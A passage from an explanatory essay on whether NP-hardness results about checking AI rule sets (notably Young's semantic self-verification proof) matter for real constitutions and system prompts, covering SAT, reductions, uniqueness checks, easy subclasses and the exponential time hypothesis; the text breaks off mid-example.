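# Whether worst-case hardness proofs tell us anything about verifying real AI instructions

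## Rules, satisfiability and the meaning of NP-hard

People who build AI systems increasingly steer them with written instructions. Some are long statements of principle, which developers call constitutions or model specifications. Others are system prompts, the text that a company places ahead of every conversation its chatbot has. A system's rule set is all the instructions it is meant to follow, and people naturally want to check that the system has read them correctly and obeys them. Computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that measures how hard problems are, can be used to study how much time and memory such a check needs.

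Several recent papers prove that these checks are intractable in general, or impossible. Young (2025), in *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification*, proved that deciding whether a rule set has any consistent reading is NP-complete, and concluded that training a model on a written constitution cannot yield verified guarantees. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) goes further, listing five mathematical barriers and treating each as enough to show that alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, is impossible. Critics reply that a result about instructions in general need not apply to the ones people actually write. Their reply relies on a point made in the essay *NP-hard problems aren't always hard*, that no such proof shows how common the worst cases are. Judging between the two sides requires some terms, mostly from logic.

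### From rules to formulas

Take a small assistant that answers questions for a public library. It has three rules:

1. Tell readers when a book is due back.
2. Never disclose borrowing records to anyone but the borrower.
3. Treat people without a library card as readers too.

Three words or phrases in the library's rules have two readings each. "Readers" could mean anyone who asks, or only the person who has the book at home. "When" could mean the exact date, or a rough one like "later this month". "Borrowing records" could include due dates or leave them out. Each of these words or phrases is a term, and an interpretation picks one reading for every term, so the rules have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 interpretations.

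A logician would replace each term with a variable, a letter that is either true or false. Let r be true if "readers" means anyone who asks, w if "when" means the exact date, and b if "borrowing records" include due dates. A literal is a variable or its negation, such as r or ¬r ("not r"). A clause joins literals with "or". The first two rules collide in just one situation, when anyone may ask, the answer must be exact and the date is confidential, and a clause that forbids this situation is (¬r ∨ ¬w ∨ ¬b). The third rule forces the wide reading of "readers", because someone without a card cannot have a book at home, so it adds the one-literal clause (r). Clauses joined with "and" form a formula in conjunctive normal form:

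(¬r ∨ ¬w ∨ ¬b) ∧ (r)

SAT, the satisfiability problem, is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes the formula true. Setting r and w to true and b to false makes the library's formula true, so it is satisfiable. No assignment makes r ∧ ¬r true. 3-SAT is the version of SAT that allows at most three literals in a clause, a limit the library's formula already meets.

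The remaining terms classify problems by difficulty. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most a constant multiple of a fixed power of the input's size, such as n². The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that such algorithms solve. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. SAT is in NP because a satisfying assignment serves as the certificate. A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has such a certificate. Deciding whether a formula has no satisfying assignment is a coNP problem, because a satisfying assignment certifies a "no". No one knows of a kind of short certificate that would confirm a "yes" for every unsatisfiable formula.

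A reduction translates each instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer, in polynomial time. For example, the four-literal clause (p ∨ q ∨ s ∨ t) becomes (p ∨ q ∨ x) ∧ (¬x ∨ s ∨ t), where x is a new variable, and repeating this step turns any SAT formula in conjunctive normal form into a 3-SAT formula. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Stephen Cook in 1971 and Leonid Levin in 1973 independently showed that SAT is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for SAT would give one for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe no such algorithm exists, but whether P equals NP remains open.

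### What "worst case" covers

A problem is a question with a blank in it: "is the formula ___ satisfiable?" An instance fills the blank. An algorithm solves the problem only if it is right on every instance of every size, and complexity theorists time it by its slowest instance at each size:

T(n) = the largest number of steps the algorithm takes on any instance of size n

Polynomial time means that T(n) ≤ c·nᵏ for some fixed c and k and every n. One slow formula at each size is enough to break the bound, even if the algorithm solves all the others instantly.

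If P and NP differ, the NP-hardness of a problem means that for every correct algorithm and every polynomial, there are infinitely many instances on which the algorithm's running time exceeds the polynomial. These instances can depend on the algorithm, so those that are slow for one algorithm may be easy for another. NP-hardness also does not determine how common they are, and they might be one instance in a trillion or nearly all of them.

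It also follows that no single rule set is NP-hard. A constitution with all its terms and readings written out would be one instance, and any finite list of instances has a fast algorithm, namely a program that stores the answers. This is little help in practice, because somebody has to find the answers first. NP-hardness is a property of infinite families of rule sets, so any argument that applies it to a particular document has to rely on a family that contains that document.

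### Four different checks

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from using "verification" for at least four tasks. The library assistant keeps them apart.

The compliance check tests whether one answer obeys rules whose interpretation is already settled. Suppose the library has decided on r true, w true, b false. A visitor without a card asks about *Middlemarch*, and the assistant replies that it is due on 14 March. A checker goes through the rules and passes the answer: the visitor counts as a reader, the date is exact, and due dates are not confidential. If the library had settled on r true, w false, b true, the same reply would break the second rule. Either way, the checker makes one pass through the rules, which takes polynomial time as long as each rule is easy to evaluate. Some rules are not easy to evaluate, even when they are short. For example, no algorithm can correctly apply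 "Never hand over a program that runs forever" to every program.

The consistency check determines whether any interpretation satisfies all the rules, a problem that Young proved NP-complete. The hard part is searching through the 2ⁿ interpretations of n terms. By Young's count, testing one interpretation against m constraints takes a number of steps proportional to m + n. Young then claims, based on the NP-completeness result, that an AI cannot exhaustively verify its *compliance* with a complex constitution, but that is a different task unless the system must also find the interpretation itself.

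A rule set can pass the consistency check and still be dangerously vague. Three of the library's eight interpretations are valid, and they differ on whether due dates are confidential. The uniqueness check catches this by testing whether a valid interpretation exists and whether all valid ones agree on the terms that matter for safety. If the library adds "always give the exact date", w must be true, b must then be false, and the rules pass. If it also adds "due dates are borrowing records", no valid interpretation is left. If the check didn't require at least one valid interpretation, this last rule set would pass by default, because no two valid interpretations would differ.

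The uniqueness check thus joins an NP condition (a valid interpretation exists) to a coNP condition (no two valid interpretations conflict on a safety term), which places it in the class DP ("difference polynomial time"). Young conjectures that it is DP-complete, meaning as hard as any problem in that class, and a short reduction proves it. The standard DP-complete problem is to decide, given two formulas F and G, whether F is satisfiable and G is not. We can assume that F and G use separate variables. The reduction keeps the clauses of F as they are and adds the literal ¬s to every clause of G, where s is a new term and the only safety term. (Splitting clauses as above keeps them to three literals.) If F is satisfiable, there is a valid interpretation with s false, and there is one with s true only if G is also satisfiable. So a valid interpretation exists and all valid interpretations agree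 on s exactly when F is satisfiable and G is not.

The model check determines whether the trained network that produces the answers obeys the rules on every possible input. Even after settling all its terms, the library might not know whether some odd phrasing would get the assistant to disclose a neighbour's loans. How hard this check is depends on how one idealises the network. In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) classes it as NP-hard for feedforward networks, in which signals pass once from input to output. For architectures that can simulate any computer program, it is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right verdict in every case, however long it runs. Agarwal places deployed language models under the NP-hard result because they have fixed context windows and finite numerical precision.

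A result on transformers, the architecture behind most language models, falls between these two. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies a simplified kind in which each position attends to exactly one other. Even deciding whether such a transformer accepts any input is EXPSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem solvable with an exponential amount of memory. The problem is this hard partly because inputs can be any length. Bergsträßer and colleagues built transformers whose shortest accepted input is doubly exponential in the size of the network, which is far too long to serve as a certificate and would be ruled out by a fixed context window.

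| Check | What it asks | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Does this answer obey the rules, read in this way? | Polynomial, if each rule is easy to evaluate |
| Consistency | Does any interpretation satisfy all the rules? | NP-complete |
| Uniqueness | Does a valid interpretation exist, and do all valid ones agree on the safety terms? | In DP: an NP condition joined to a coNP condition |
| Model | Does this model obey the rules on every input? | From NP-hard to undecidable, depending on the kind of model |

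Passing one check does not guarantee passing the others. A model can fail to follow a consistent set of rules, and it can give a thousand compliant answers before its first bad one.

### Hard classes with easy members

All the entries in the table describe whole classes of instances, and a proof that a class is hard doesn't by itself show whether a subclass is hard. SAT, for example, stays NP-complete when clauses are limited to three literals but becomes easy when they are limited to two. A two-literal clause (p ∨ q) amounts to "if not p, then q", so an algorithm can follow chains of implications and look for a variable that implies its own negation and is implied by it.

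Formulas that mix two- and three-literal clauses fall in between. The lecture notes *Some Improved SAT Algorithms* (Vassilevska Williams and Williams, 2024) describe a method in which the number of rounds depends on t, the number of three-literal clauses. Each round deletes one literal at random from each three-literal clause and solves the two-literal formula that remains. If the original formula has a satisfying assignment, each shortened clause is still true under it with probability at least 2/3, so about 20 × (3/2)ᵗ rounds will almost certainly find a solution. That is about 1,150 rounds for ten three-literal clauses, however many two-literal clauses the formula has, and about 8 × 10¹⁸ for a hundred, although both formulas are instances of the same NP-complete problem.

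Undecidable problems also have easy subclasses. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) points out that the classic undecidable question, whether a program halts, is decidable for some programming languages expressive enough to write device drivers. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, prove that no algorithm can decide alignment for arbitrary models, and argue for building models out of operations already proven aligned. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, explain that undecidability rules out a single procedure that sorts all programs into safe and unsafe, but not a proof that a particular program is safe. Engineers have proved an operating-system kernel and a compiler correct.

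*Limits of Uniform Certification in the Standard Turing Model* (2026) disputes this, arguing that Rice's theorem still applies to a class of one program. Under that theorem, no algorithm can sort all programs by any non-trivial feature of what they compute. The argument seems mistaken, because the correct verdict for one program is a single word, and a program that prints that word decides the class. The paper is more convincing when it says that a finite set of tests cannot establish a claim about all inputs, and Kang and Kim agree. They add that the search for a proof may fail, and that some safe programs have no safety proof within a given formal theory.

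Some of the impossibility papers draw the same boundary. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) limits its impossibility result to universal verification and recommends certificates for individual instances. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, surveys hardness results from NP-complete to undecidable and grants that they leave room for restricted systems that are easy to verify. Großmann still defends worst-case analysis for general guarantees, because they must hold in rare and difficult cases too. This is fair for a tool that must accept any customer's rule set, but a developer checking one constitution needs a much narrower guarantee.

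So the dispute depends on whether the rule sets that people actually write form an easy subclass. For the consistency check, showing that they do would take a theorem that every rule set with a certain feature is easy to check, and a measurement showing that real documents have that feature. Good candidates for the feature include having few terms that interact, or a few key terms that settle all the rest. The measurement is harder to get than the theorem, because constitutions and system prompts are written in prose, and nobody has marked the terms or written out the clauses.

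## The proof that checking an AI's reading of its rules is NP-complete

In a March 2026 paper at EACL, a computational linguistics conference, the Cambridge computer scientist Young proved that the consistency check is NP-complete. Young calls the problem Semantic Self-Verification and introduces it by asking whether an AI system can verify that it has correctly interpreted the rules meant to govern it, a question the proof only partly answers.

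### The definitions

An instance of Young's problem consists of a statement S and a "semantic framework" F. The framework lists ambiguous terms t₁, …, tₙ, two possible readings for each (call them 0 and 1), and a set of constraints. A constraint is a condition on the readings of some of the terms, for example that t₂ cannot have reading 1 if t₁ has reading 0. The framework also includes a function that generates all 2ⁿ interpretations and another that checks whether a given interpretation satisfies every constraint.

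The statement S is a claim about its own terms, and the answer to the instance is "yes" if the claim is true. In the proof, the claim is always that at least one interpretation of those terms satisfies all of S's constraints. The self-reference doesn't create a paradox, as it does in "this sentence is false", because the claim is about a list of terms and constraints and not about its own truth. Anyone could ask the same question about the same list and get the same answer, so the self-reference adds no difficulty.

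The general definition is broader than the theorem. It allows a statement S to claim anything about its own semantic properties, including that *no* interpretation satisfies its constraints. Confirming that claim is coNP-complete, and a valid interpretation would refute it rather than certify it. The proof of NP-completeness therefore covers only statements that claim a valid interpretation exists, which makes the problem the same as the consistency check.

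### From 3-SAT to rules

To prove the problem NP-hard, Young translates any 3-SAT formula into a framework and a statement. Take the formula

(x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ x₃) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ ¬x₃)

The translation has four steps:

1. Create a term tᵢ for each variable xᵢ.
2. Let reading 1 of tᵢ stand for "xᵢ is true" and reading 0 for "xᵢ is false".
3. Turn each clause into a constraint. The first clause becomes "t₁ has reading 1, or t₂ has reading 0, or t₃ has reading 1".
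4. Add the statement that some interpretation satisfies all the constraints.

A formula with n variables and m clauses yields n terms and m constraints, and the work grows in proportion to n + m.

The translation must also preserve the answer, so the rules must have a valid interpretation exactly when the formula is satisfiable. If the formula is satisfiable, say with x₁ and x₂ true and x₃ false, we give t₁ and t₂ reading 1 and t₃ reading 0. Every clause contains a true literal (x₁ in the first, x₂ in the second), and the corresponding reading meets the matching constraint, so the interpretation is valid. Conversely, if some interpretation is valid, its readings give the truth values of the variables. The interpretation meets each constraint through at least one of the listed conditions, and the corresponding literal makes the clause true, so the formula is satisfiable.

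A polynomial-time algorithm for the consistency check would therefore give one for 3-SAT, which makes the check NP-hard. It is also in NP, because a valid interpretation is a short certificate. A computer confirms that each term has one of its two readings and checks each constraint, which involves at most three terms. Young makes this argument only for constraints from 3-SAT clauses, but it works for any constraints a computer can evaluate in polynomial time.

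### SAT under another name

The translation only renames things. Variables become terms, truth values become readings, clauses become constraints, and a satisfying assignment becomes a valid interpretation. Reversing the renaming turns any rule set with constraints of this kind into a formula.

A reduction is allowed to be trivial, so this gives no reason to doubt the theorem. A checker that worked for all rule sets of this form would be a SAT solver. Hard rule sets can also be written in plain English. A rule such as "either 'reader' has its wide meaning, or 'when' has its loose one, or 'records' leaves out due dates" expresses a clause, and any 3-SAT formula could be written out this way.

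But the proof uses no fact about language, ambiguity or AI. The terms t₁ to tₙ are labels with no meaning, and all the hardness comes from the Cook–Levin theorem, so the proof gives no evidence about which constraints arise when people write instructions for a chatbot. And because the renaming works in both directions, every easy subclass of SAT corresponds to an easy subclass of rule sets.

The theorem also doesn't fully match the question Young starts from. It shows that finding a consistent reading from scratch is hard when someone has already listed the terms, the readings and the constraints. Testing an interpretation that a system already has is the easy half of the proof. If "correctly interpreted" means "as the authors intended", the search may not help either, because the framework doesn't record what they intended. The library's three rules have three valid interpretations, and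 only the librarians know which one they meant.

### Helpful, honest and private

Young illustrates the problem with an assistant that has three principles: be helpful, be honest and protect privacy. Each has two readings:

- "Helpful" means providing what users request (0) or serving their best interests (1).
- "Honest" means not stating falsehoods (0) or actively correcting misconceptions (1).
- "Privacy" means not sharing data externally (0) or not recording conversations (1).

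Young adds two constraints. If "helpful" means providing what users request, "privacy" can't mean not recording conversations, because effective responses need the conversation history. If "honest" means correcting misconceptions, "helpful" must mean serving best interests, because a correction may contradict an explicit request. With h, o and p true when "helpful", "honest" and "privacy" have reading 1, the constraints are

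(h ∨ ¬p) ∧ (h ∨ ¬o)

Young counts the eight interpretations but doesn't say how many are valid. Five are:

| Helpful | Honest | Privacy | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | No falsehoods | No sharing | Yes |
| Requests | No falsehoods | No recording | No: breaks the first constraint |
| Requests | Corrects | No sharing | No: breaks the second |
| Requests | Corrects | No recording | No: breaks both |
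| Best interests | Either | Either | Yes, all four |

The modelling is debatable. An assistant could refrain from both sharing data and recording conversations, but the framework makes it choose between the two. The second constraint also turns "a correction *may* contradict a request" into a flat prohibition. Somebody has to make decisions like these before any formula exists.

The example as it stands is easy to check, for three separate reasons. Both clauses have two literals, so it is a 2-SAT formula. Both are also Horn clauses, which have at most one positive literal. They mean "if p then h" and "if o then h", and an algorithm can check such rules by following the implications forward. Finally, the interaction graph, which has a point for each term and a line between any two terms that occur in the same constraint, is a path, o – h – p. An algorithm can work from one end to the other,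 keeping track of which readings are still possible. Any one of these features would keep the consistency check polynomial for a rule set with a thousand terms.

Young says the problem is hard because n terms give 2ⁿ interpretations. But a 2-SAT formula with n variables also has 2ⁿ assignments, and algorithms solve it without listing them. Young adds that choosing a meaning for one term restricts the choices for others, but this is also true of 2-SAT. The hardness of 3-SAT comes from formulas whose clauses combine three literals in arbitrary patterns, and the example has no such clause.

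Every constraint that Young states in terms of actual principles involves two terms, as does the sample constraint in the definitions. The only three-term constraints are copied from 3-SAT clauses. To argue that ordinary language already has semantic constraints, Young cites Noam Chomsky's sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously". The clashes Young finds in it are also pairwise, between "colorless" and "green", between "ideas" and their physical properties, and between "sleep" and "furiously". If each term has two readings, a rule set of any length with only pairwise constraints is a 2-SAT formula.

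Three-way conflicts do occur in ordinary rules, though. The library's first clause, (¬r ∨ ¬w ∨ ¬b), means that three readings can't all hold together. It is a Horn clause because it has no positive literal, but not every three-way conflict will be Horn.

### More than two readings

The pairwise pattern is also less reassuring when terms have more than two readings. "Readers", for example, could mean anyone who asks, anyone with a library card, or only the current borrower. A graph is 3-colourable if each of its points can have one of three colours without any line joining two points of the same colour. Riege and Rothe (2006) note in *Completeness in the Boolean Hierarchy* that deciding whether a graph is 3-colourable is NP-complete, while the version with two colours is in P. A graph becomes a rule set if each point is a term, each colour is a reading, and each line is a constraint that two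 terms can't have matching readings. The consistency check is then NP-complete even though no constraint involves more than two terms.

Young notes that ⌈log₂ k⌉ binary variables can encode k readings, so a term with three readings needs two variables. Ruling out one combination of readings for two such terms then takes a clause of four literals, and the fast algorithm for 2-SAT no longer applies. This supports Young's claim, in the section on limitations, that the hardness is not an artefact of allowing only two readings.

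Young conjectures that realistic versions of the problem are harder still, perhaps as hard as any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. One reason is that the meaning of a rule may depend on how the system handled an earlier rule, which may depend on another, and so on. Another is that constraints might alternate between "for every" and "there exists", as in "for every reading of the first term there must be a reading of the second such that…". The conjecture is plausible, since deciding whether formulas with such alternations are true is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

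Young argues that if even the simplified problem is NP-complete, the one in real systems is unlikely to be simpler, but this conclusion is less secure than the proof itself. Hardness carries over to any larger class of instances, but not to the much smaller class of documents that people write. A checker for everything a language can express therefore has at least the same worst case.

### Seven kinds of harm

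Young also takes a practical example from *Constitutional AI* (2022), a paper on a training method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own responses according to written principles. The example is a prompt for the model to identify ways in which its last response is "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal". Young calls this "something analogous to 7-SAT", the version of SAT with seven literals to a clause, and uses it to illustrate a constitution whose clauses form a knot.

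The comparison fails because the list is a single clause with seven literals, which is trivial to satisfy since 127 of the 128 possible assignments make it true. A 7-SAT formula can be hard when it has many clauses that share variables and impose conflicting constraints.

Besides, the clause is true of a *bad* response. A response complies with the principle only if the clause is false, meaning it is not harmful, not unethical, and so on down the list. That is a conjunction of seven one-literal clauses. Only one of the 128 assignments satisfies it, but no search is needed because each literal can be checked separately, so seven tests take about seven times as long as one, not 2⁷ times. The prompt's revision request makes the conjunction explicit by telling the model to remove "any and all" such content. Another revision request in *Constitutional AI* makes the same kind of demand but ends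 its list with "and illegal" where the first has "or illegal", so the English "and" or "or" does not reliably show which logical connective is meant.

Adding more prompts of this kind doesn't create a conflict either. Other requests in *Constitutional AI* name content that is insensitive, derogatory or socially inappropriate. Each adds another prohibition, and prohibitions can't contradict one another. A conflict requires an opposing demand, such as a rule that the assistant must answer the user's question in full.

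The literals in this example also describe a response, whereas the variables in Young's theorem stand for readings of terms. Going through the list is therefore a compliance check. Giving each of the seven words two readings could turn it into a consistency check, but the prompt rules out none of the 128 combinations, so the check would pass at once. The difficult part is deciding whether a particular response is unethical or toxic. A model can easily get this wrong, but that is because the words are vague, and the difficulty would remain if the list had only one word.

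### When several interpretations are valid

The three-principle example is consistent but ambiguous. Each of the three terms has both readings among the five valid interpretations, so the rule set fails the uniqueness check whichever term matters for safety. Young argues that a system should then halt or ask a human operator, instead of picking a valid interpretation that its operators may not have intended. If the operator says that "helpful" means providing what users request, only one interpretation remains, the first row of the table. If the operator chooses "best interests" instead, four remain, and the system has to ask again.

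Young expects the uniqueness check to be strictly harder than the consistency check if the uniqueness check is DP-complete, as conjectured. The reduction given earlier, which is not in Young's paper, proves that it is DP-complete by combining a formula F with the rule "if s then G", where s is the only safety term.

A small example shows why it matters that s is the only safety term. Let F be (a), and let G be (b) ∧ (¬b), which is unsatisfiable. The combined rules are (a) ∧ (¬s ∨ b) ∧ (¬s ∨ ¬b). They force a to be true and s to be false but leave b free, so there are two valid interpretations. Both interpretations agree on s, so the rule set passes. If b were also a safety term, the rule set would fail because the interpretations differ on b.

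When every term is a safety term, the uniqueness check becomes UNIQUE-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a formula has exactly one satisfying assignment. Young mistakenly calls UNIQUE-SAT the canonical DP-complete problem. The textbook chapter *The Polynomial Hierarchy* says that UNIQUE-SAT is neither known nor believed to be DP-complete. It proves DP-completeness for the problem used in the reduction, which is to decide whether a formula F is satisfiable and a formula G is not.

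Valiant and Vazirani proved that UNIQUE-SAT is DP-hard under *randomized* reductions, which are translations that use random choices and may fail. Their translation turns a satisfiable formula of length n into one with exactly one solution with probability at least 1/(4n), and never does so for an unsatisfiable formula. For a formula of length 1,000, that guarantee is only 1 in 4,000. Chang and Rohatgi, in *On Unique Satisfiability and Randomized Reductions*, call this definition of a randomized reduction "never quite satisfying", because the guarantee can shrink towards zero as formulas get longer.

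For many problems, one could fix this by running the translation many times and combining the results into a single instance whose answer is "yes" if any of them succeeded. But Chang, Kadin and Rohatgi proved in *On Unique Satisfiability and the Threshold Behavior of Randomized Reductions* that UNIQUE-SAT has no general way of combining instances like this unless the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes built on NP, collapses to a low level. Most researchers expect no such collapse. The paper also shows that UNIQUE-SAT is complete for a larger class than DP under the same weak reductions, so completeness of this kind doesn't determine exactly how hard a problem is.

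The mistake doesn't undermine Young's conjecture, because under the conjecture whoever writes a rule set can choose which terms matter for safety. The reduction from F and G can leave F with any number of solutions, provided that they don't affect s. A reduction to UNIQUE-SAT would have to eliminate all but one of them.

In practice, the uniqueness check adds only modest difficulty. *The Polynomial Hierarchy* describes DP as the class of problems that two questions to a SAT solver can settle, where the answer must be "yes" to one and "no" to the other. For a rule set, the solver first searches for any valid interpretation. It then searches again with an added clause that requires at least one safety term to have a different reading. The rule set passes if the first search finds an interpretation and the second finds none.

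Checking also stays easy for easy rule sets. If all the clauses are Horn rules, or all have at most two literals, a checker can test each safety term separately by adding a one-literal clause that flips the term's reading. The new clause keeps the formula in its easy class, so k safety terms take at most k + 1 quick checks.

### What Young concludes

Young concludes that methods such as constitutional AI "are not, and cannot be, exercises in verified guarantees", and that developers should see them as heuristics. Young extends the argument to training, in which a model produces preference data by judging responses against the principles, and the final model learns a statistical pattern from that data. Young treats the cycle of critique and rewriting as a practical instance of the consistency check, infers that the judging model must be using shortcuts, and calls the whole method "an approximation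 of an approximation".

The first half of the conclusion is right, but it doesn't depend on complexity theory. A model that judges responses by learned intuition gives no proof that its judgements are correct, whether the underlying problem is hard or trivial. "Cannot be" is a stronger claim, and a worst-case theorem doesn't establish it for any particular constitution. The cycle of critique and rewriting is also closer to a compliance check.

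Young's wording varies between publications. The paper says that approaches in which an AI verifies its understanding "may face" the barrier, while the abstract in the conference's online record says that any such approach "faces" it. Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, a short summary of a wider research programme, calls the barrier "provably intractable". "May face" is the most accurate of the three, because NP-completeness would prove intractability only if P and NP differ, and even then only for the problem as a whole.

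Young presents the result as a design constraint rather than a reason for pessimism about alignment. The paper recommends approximations that fail gracefully, limited verification combined with outside oversight, and constitutions written with computational difficulty in mind. Young compares this with cryptography, which made progress by building on hardness results.

In the 2025 summary, Young asks whether one could define a "bounded SSV problem", in which limits on a system's states or actions make verification tractable, but leaves the question for future work. Nobody seems to have published a reply to Young's proof.

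## What NP-hardness says about the time a check takes

Young uses the theorem to propose a response-time heuristic for judging claims about alignment, but the heuristic doesn't work for a system whose rules stay the same from one question to the next. Young argues that if a system answers a question about complex rules within the few seconds that people are willing to wait, "it cannot possibly be performing complete verification", because the proof establishes a minimum time for the worst case.

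### One fast answer

NP-hardness concerns the slowest instances of a problem, so it doesn't determine how long a particular check takes. For example, if a rule set has a thousand terms that each have two options, and each constraint involves only two terms, a laptop can check its consistency in well under a second. A fast reply therefore doesn't show that the system skipped the check.

A quick "yes" can be conclusive even when the rules interact in complicated ways. If the first interpretation the system tries meets every constraint, the check ends after one pass through the rules. The system has to rule out all the other interpretations only when the answer is "no", or when it must also determine whether the valid interpretations agree.

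NP-completeness alone doesn't give a minimum time for the worst case either, because nobody has proved that P and NP differ. The known lower bounds are very weak. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) points out that nobody has proved that any problem in NP needs circuits (networks of simple logic gates) whose size grows faster than in proportion to the input's length.

### Thirty terms

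Small rule sets are quick to check whatever their structure. Thirty terms with two readings each have 2³⁰ interpretations, or about 1.07 billion. A processor works on 64 bits at a time, so it can test 64 interpretations together. Testing a batch against a three-literal clause takes about three operations, so a hundred clauses take about 300. The whole search needs 2²⁴ batches, or roughly 5 billion operations, which takes less than two seconds on one processor core that performs 3 billion a second.

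Each additional term doubles the time. With the same hundred clauses, forty terms take about half an hour, fifty take three weeks and sixty take 57 years. A thousand cores would cut the time for sixty terms to three weeks. A hundred terms would take tens of trillions of years on one core, so this method is impractical for them.

Exhaustive search is also the crudest method. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, by the mathematical consultant John D. Cook (2026), mentions a 1985 algorithm by Monien and Speckenmeyer whose running time on any 3-SAT formula grows like 1.618ⁿ instead of 2ⁿ. For sixty terms, that reduces the count from about 10¹⁸ to 3.5 × 10¹², before multiplying by the length of the formula.

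Today's chatbots probably don't run such a search before they reply, and Young may well be right that they rely on learned shortcuts. But the evidence for that comes from how people build and train them, and a fast reply adds very little to it.

### Checking once or at every request

The consistency check takes only the rules as input, not the user's question. If the rules are fixed, a developer can run the check before release, even if it takes a month, and store the interpretation it finds. After that, each reply needs only a compliance check, so the library assistant can still answer a visitor in half a second.

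The same goes for the uniqueness check, which also has to succeed only once for each version of the rules.

Adding rules to a constitution often adds little verification work, although Young worries that it might not improve alignment if the system can't feasibly verify the larger set. Suppose a developer adds a rule with no new terms. If the stored interpretation satisfies the new rule, the larger set is still consistent, and the developer only has to check that rule to prove it. If the old rules also passed the uniqueness check, the larger set passes too, because a new rule can remove valid interpretations but can't create any. The developer needs a new search only if the stored interpretation breaks the new rule.

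Young's argument is stronger when a system assembles a new, long set of rules for each request. An AI agent that handles purchases for a company might have to combine its developer's rules with the company's spending policy, a manager's instructions for that day and the terms of a website it has just opened. Nobody could have checked that combination in advance. A vendor who promised a complete verdict on any such combination, in time that grows only polynomially with its length, would in effect be claiming that P equals NP.

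A developer can still do some of the work beforehand. Suppose the permanent rules have 200 terms, all with settled readings, and a request adds 15 more. The checker substitutes the settled readings and searches only the 2¹⁵ = 32,768 combinations that remain. It may reject a request that would be consistent under another reading of the permanent rules, but a developer would usually want that, because a customer's instructions shouldn't be able to change what a term like "confidential" means.

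If the request adds hundreds of new terms that constrain one another, the search could take too long. The checker can then stop at a time limit and report that it has no verdict, and the system can ask a person, as Young recommends when several interpretations are valid. A quick reply to such a request is a fair reason to ask the vendor how the check works, but it doesn't prove that the check was incomplete, because that combination of terms may have been easy to check.

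### Why people say "exponential"

Someone using a stopwatch test also has to decide how many seconds are too few. Young relies on the statement that NP-hard problems "typically require exponential time in the worst case", but that wouldn't follow even from a proof that P and NP differ. As Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) explain in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, such a proof would rule out polynomial time but leave open how much slower than polynomial the fastest algorithm must be.

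Some functions, such as 2^√n, eventually outgrow every polynomial but still grow much more slowly than an exponential. At n = 1,000, 2^√n is about 3.3 billion, a number of steps that a computer can take in seconds, whereas 2ⁿ has 302 digits.

People who spoke of exponential time were usually relying, knowingly or not, on the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999. Under ETH, there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables. Roughly, this would mean that every algorithm takes at least as long as trying all assignments to some fixed fraction of the variables.

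The strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH) is the conjecture that for every ε > 0 there is a clause length k for which no algorithm solves k-SAT in 2^((1−ε)n) steps. If it is true, any saving over exhaustive search shrinks towards zero as clauses get longer. SETH implies ETH, and ETH implies that P and NP differ.

Even if ETH is true, it doesn't make the stopwatch test valid, because it doesn't specify the constant c in its lower bound of 2ᶜⁿ steps. If c were 0.001, the bound for a rule set with 10,000 terms would be 1,024 steps.

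### The refutations of October 2026

ETH is false. OpenAI released a proof by one of its AI models on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic published its own shortly afterwards. According to Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October with no human input. Both companies also produced versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Researchers soon found simpler proofs. In late November, Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reported an 18-page elementary proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass.

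For any fixed clause length k, both algorithms decide whether a formula is satisfiable, and even count its satisfying assignments. Apart from a polynomial factor, they run in time

2^O(n log log n / √(log n))

The O stands for a constant factor. Because √(log n) grows faster than log log n, the exponent eventually falls below cn for every positive c. This contradicts ETH, and therefore SETH, which implies ETH. Young's translation between rules and 3-SAT formulas works in both directions, so the consistency check for rules with at most three terms each doesn't need exponential time either.

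*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains one of OpenAI's two methods with a small example. In the notation of rule sets, the example has three terms, a, b and c, and two rules, (a ∨ b) and (b ∨ c). Five of the eight interpretations are valid. Because the rules share b, a computer can't count the valid interpretations of each rule separately and multiply the counts, as it could if the rules had no term in common.

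The method therefore changes the second rule gradually:

1. Write 1 for true and 0 for false, and give each rule a score that is 1 if an interpretation satisfies it and 0 if not. The score of (b ∨ c) is 1 − (1 − b)(1 − c).
2. In the second rule only, replace b with the blend (1 − T)·b + T·c, where T is a number that works like a dial.
3. For each interpretation, multiply the scores of the two rules, then add up the results over all eight. The total is 5 − 2T.
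4. Turn the dial to T = 1. The second rule has become "c or c", which no longer mentions b, so the problem splits into one part with three solutions and another with one. Multiplying gives 3.
5. The total is a straight line in T. From its height at T = 1, which is 3, and its slope, which is −2, follow it back to T = 0. There the rules are the original ones, and the height is 5, the correct count.

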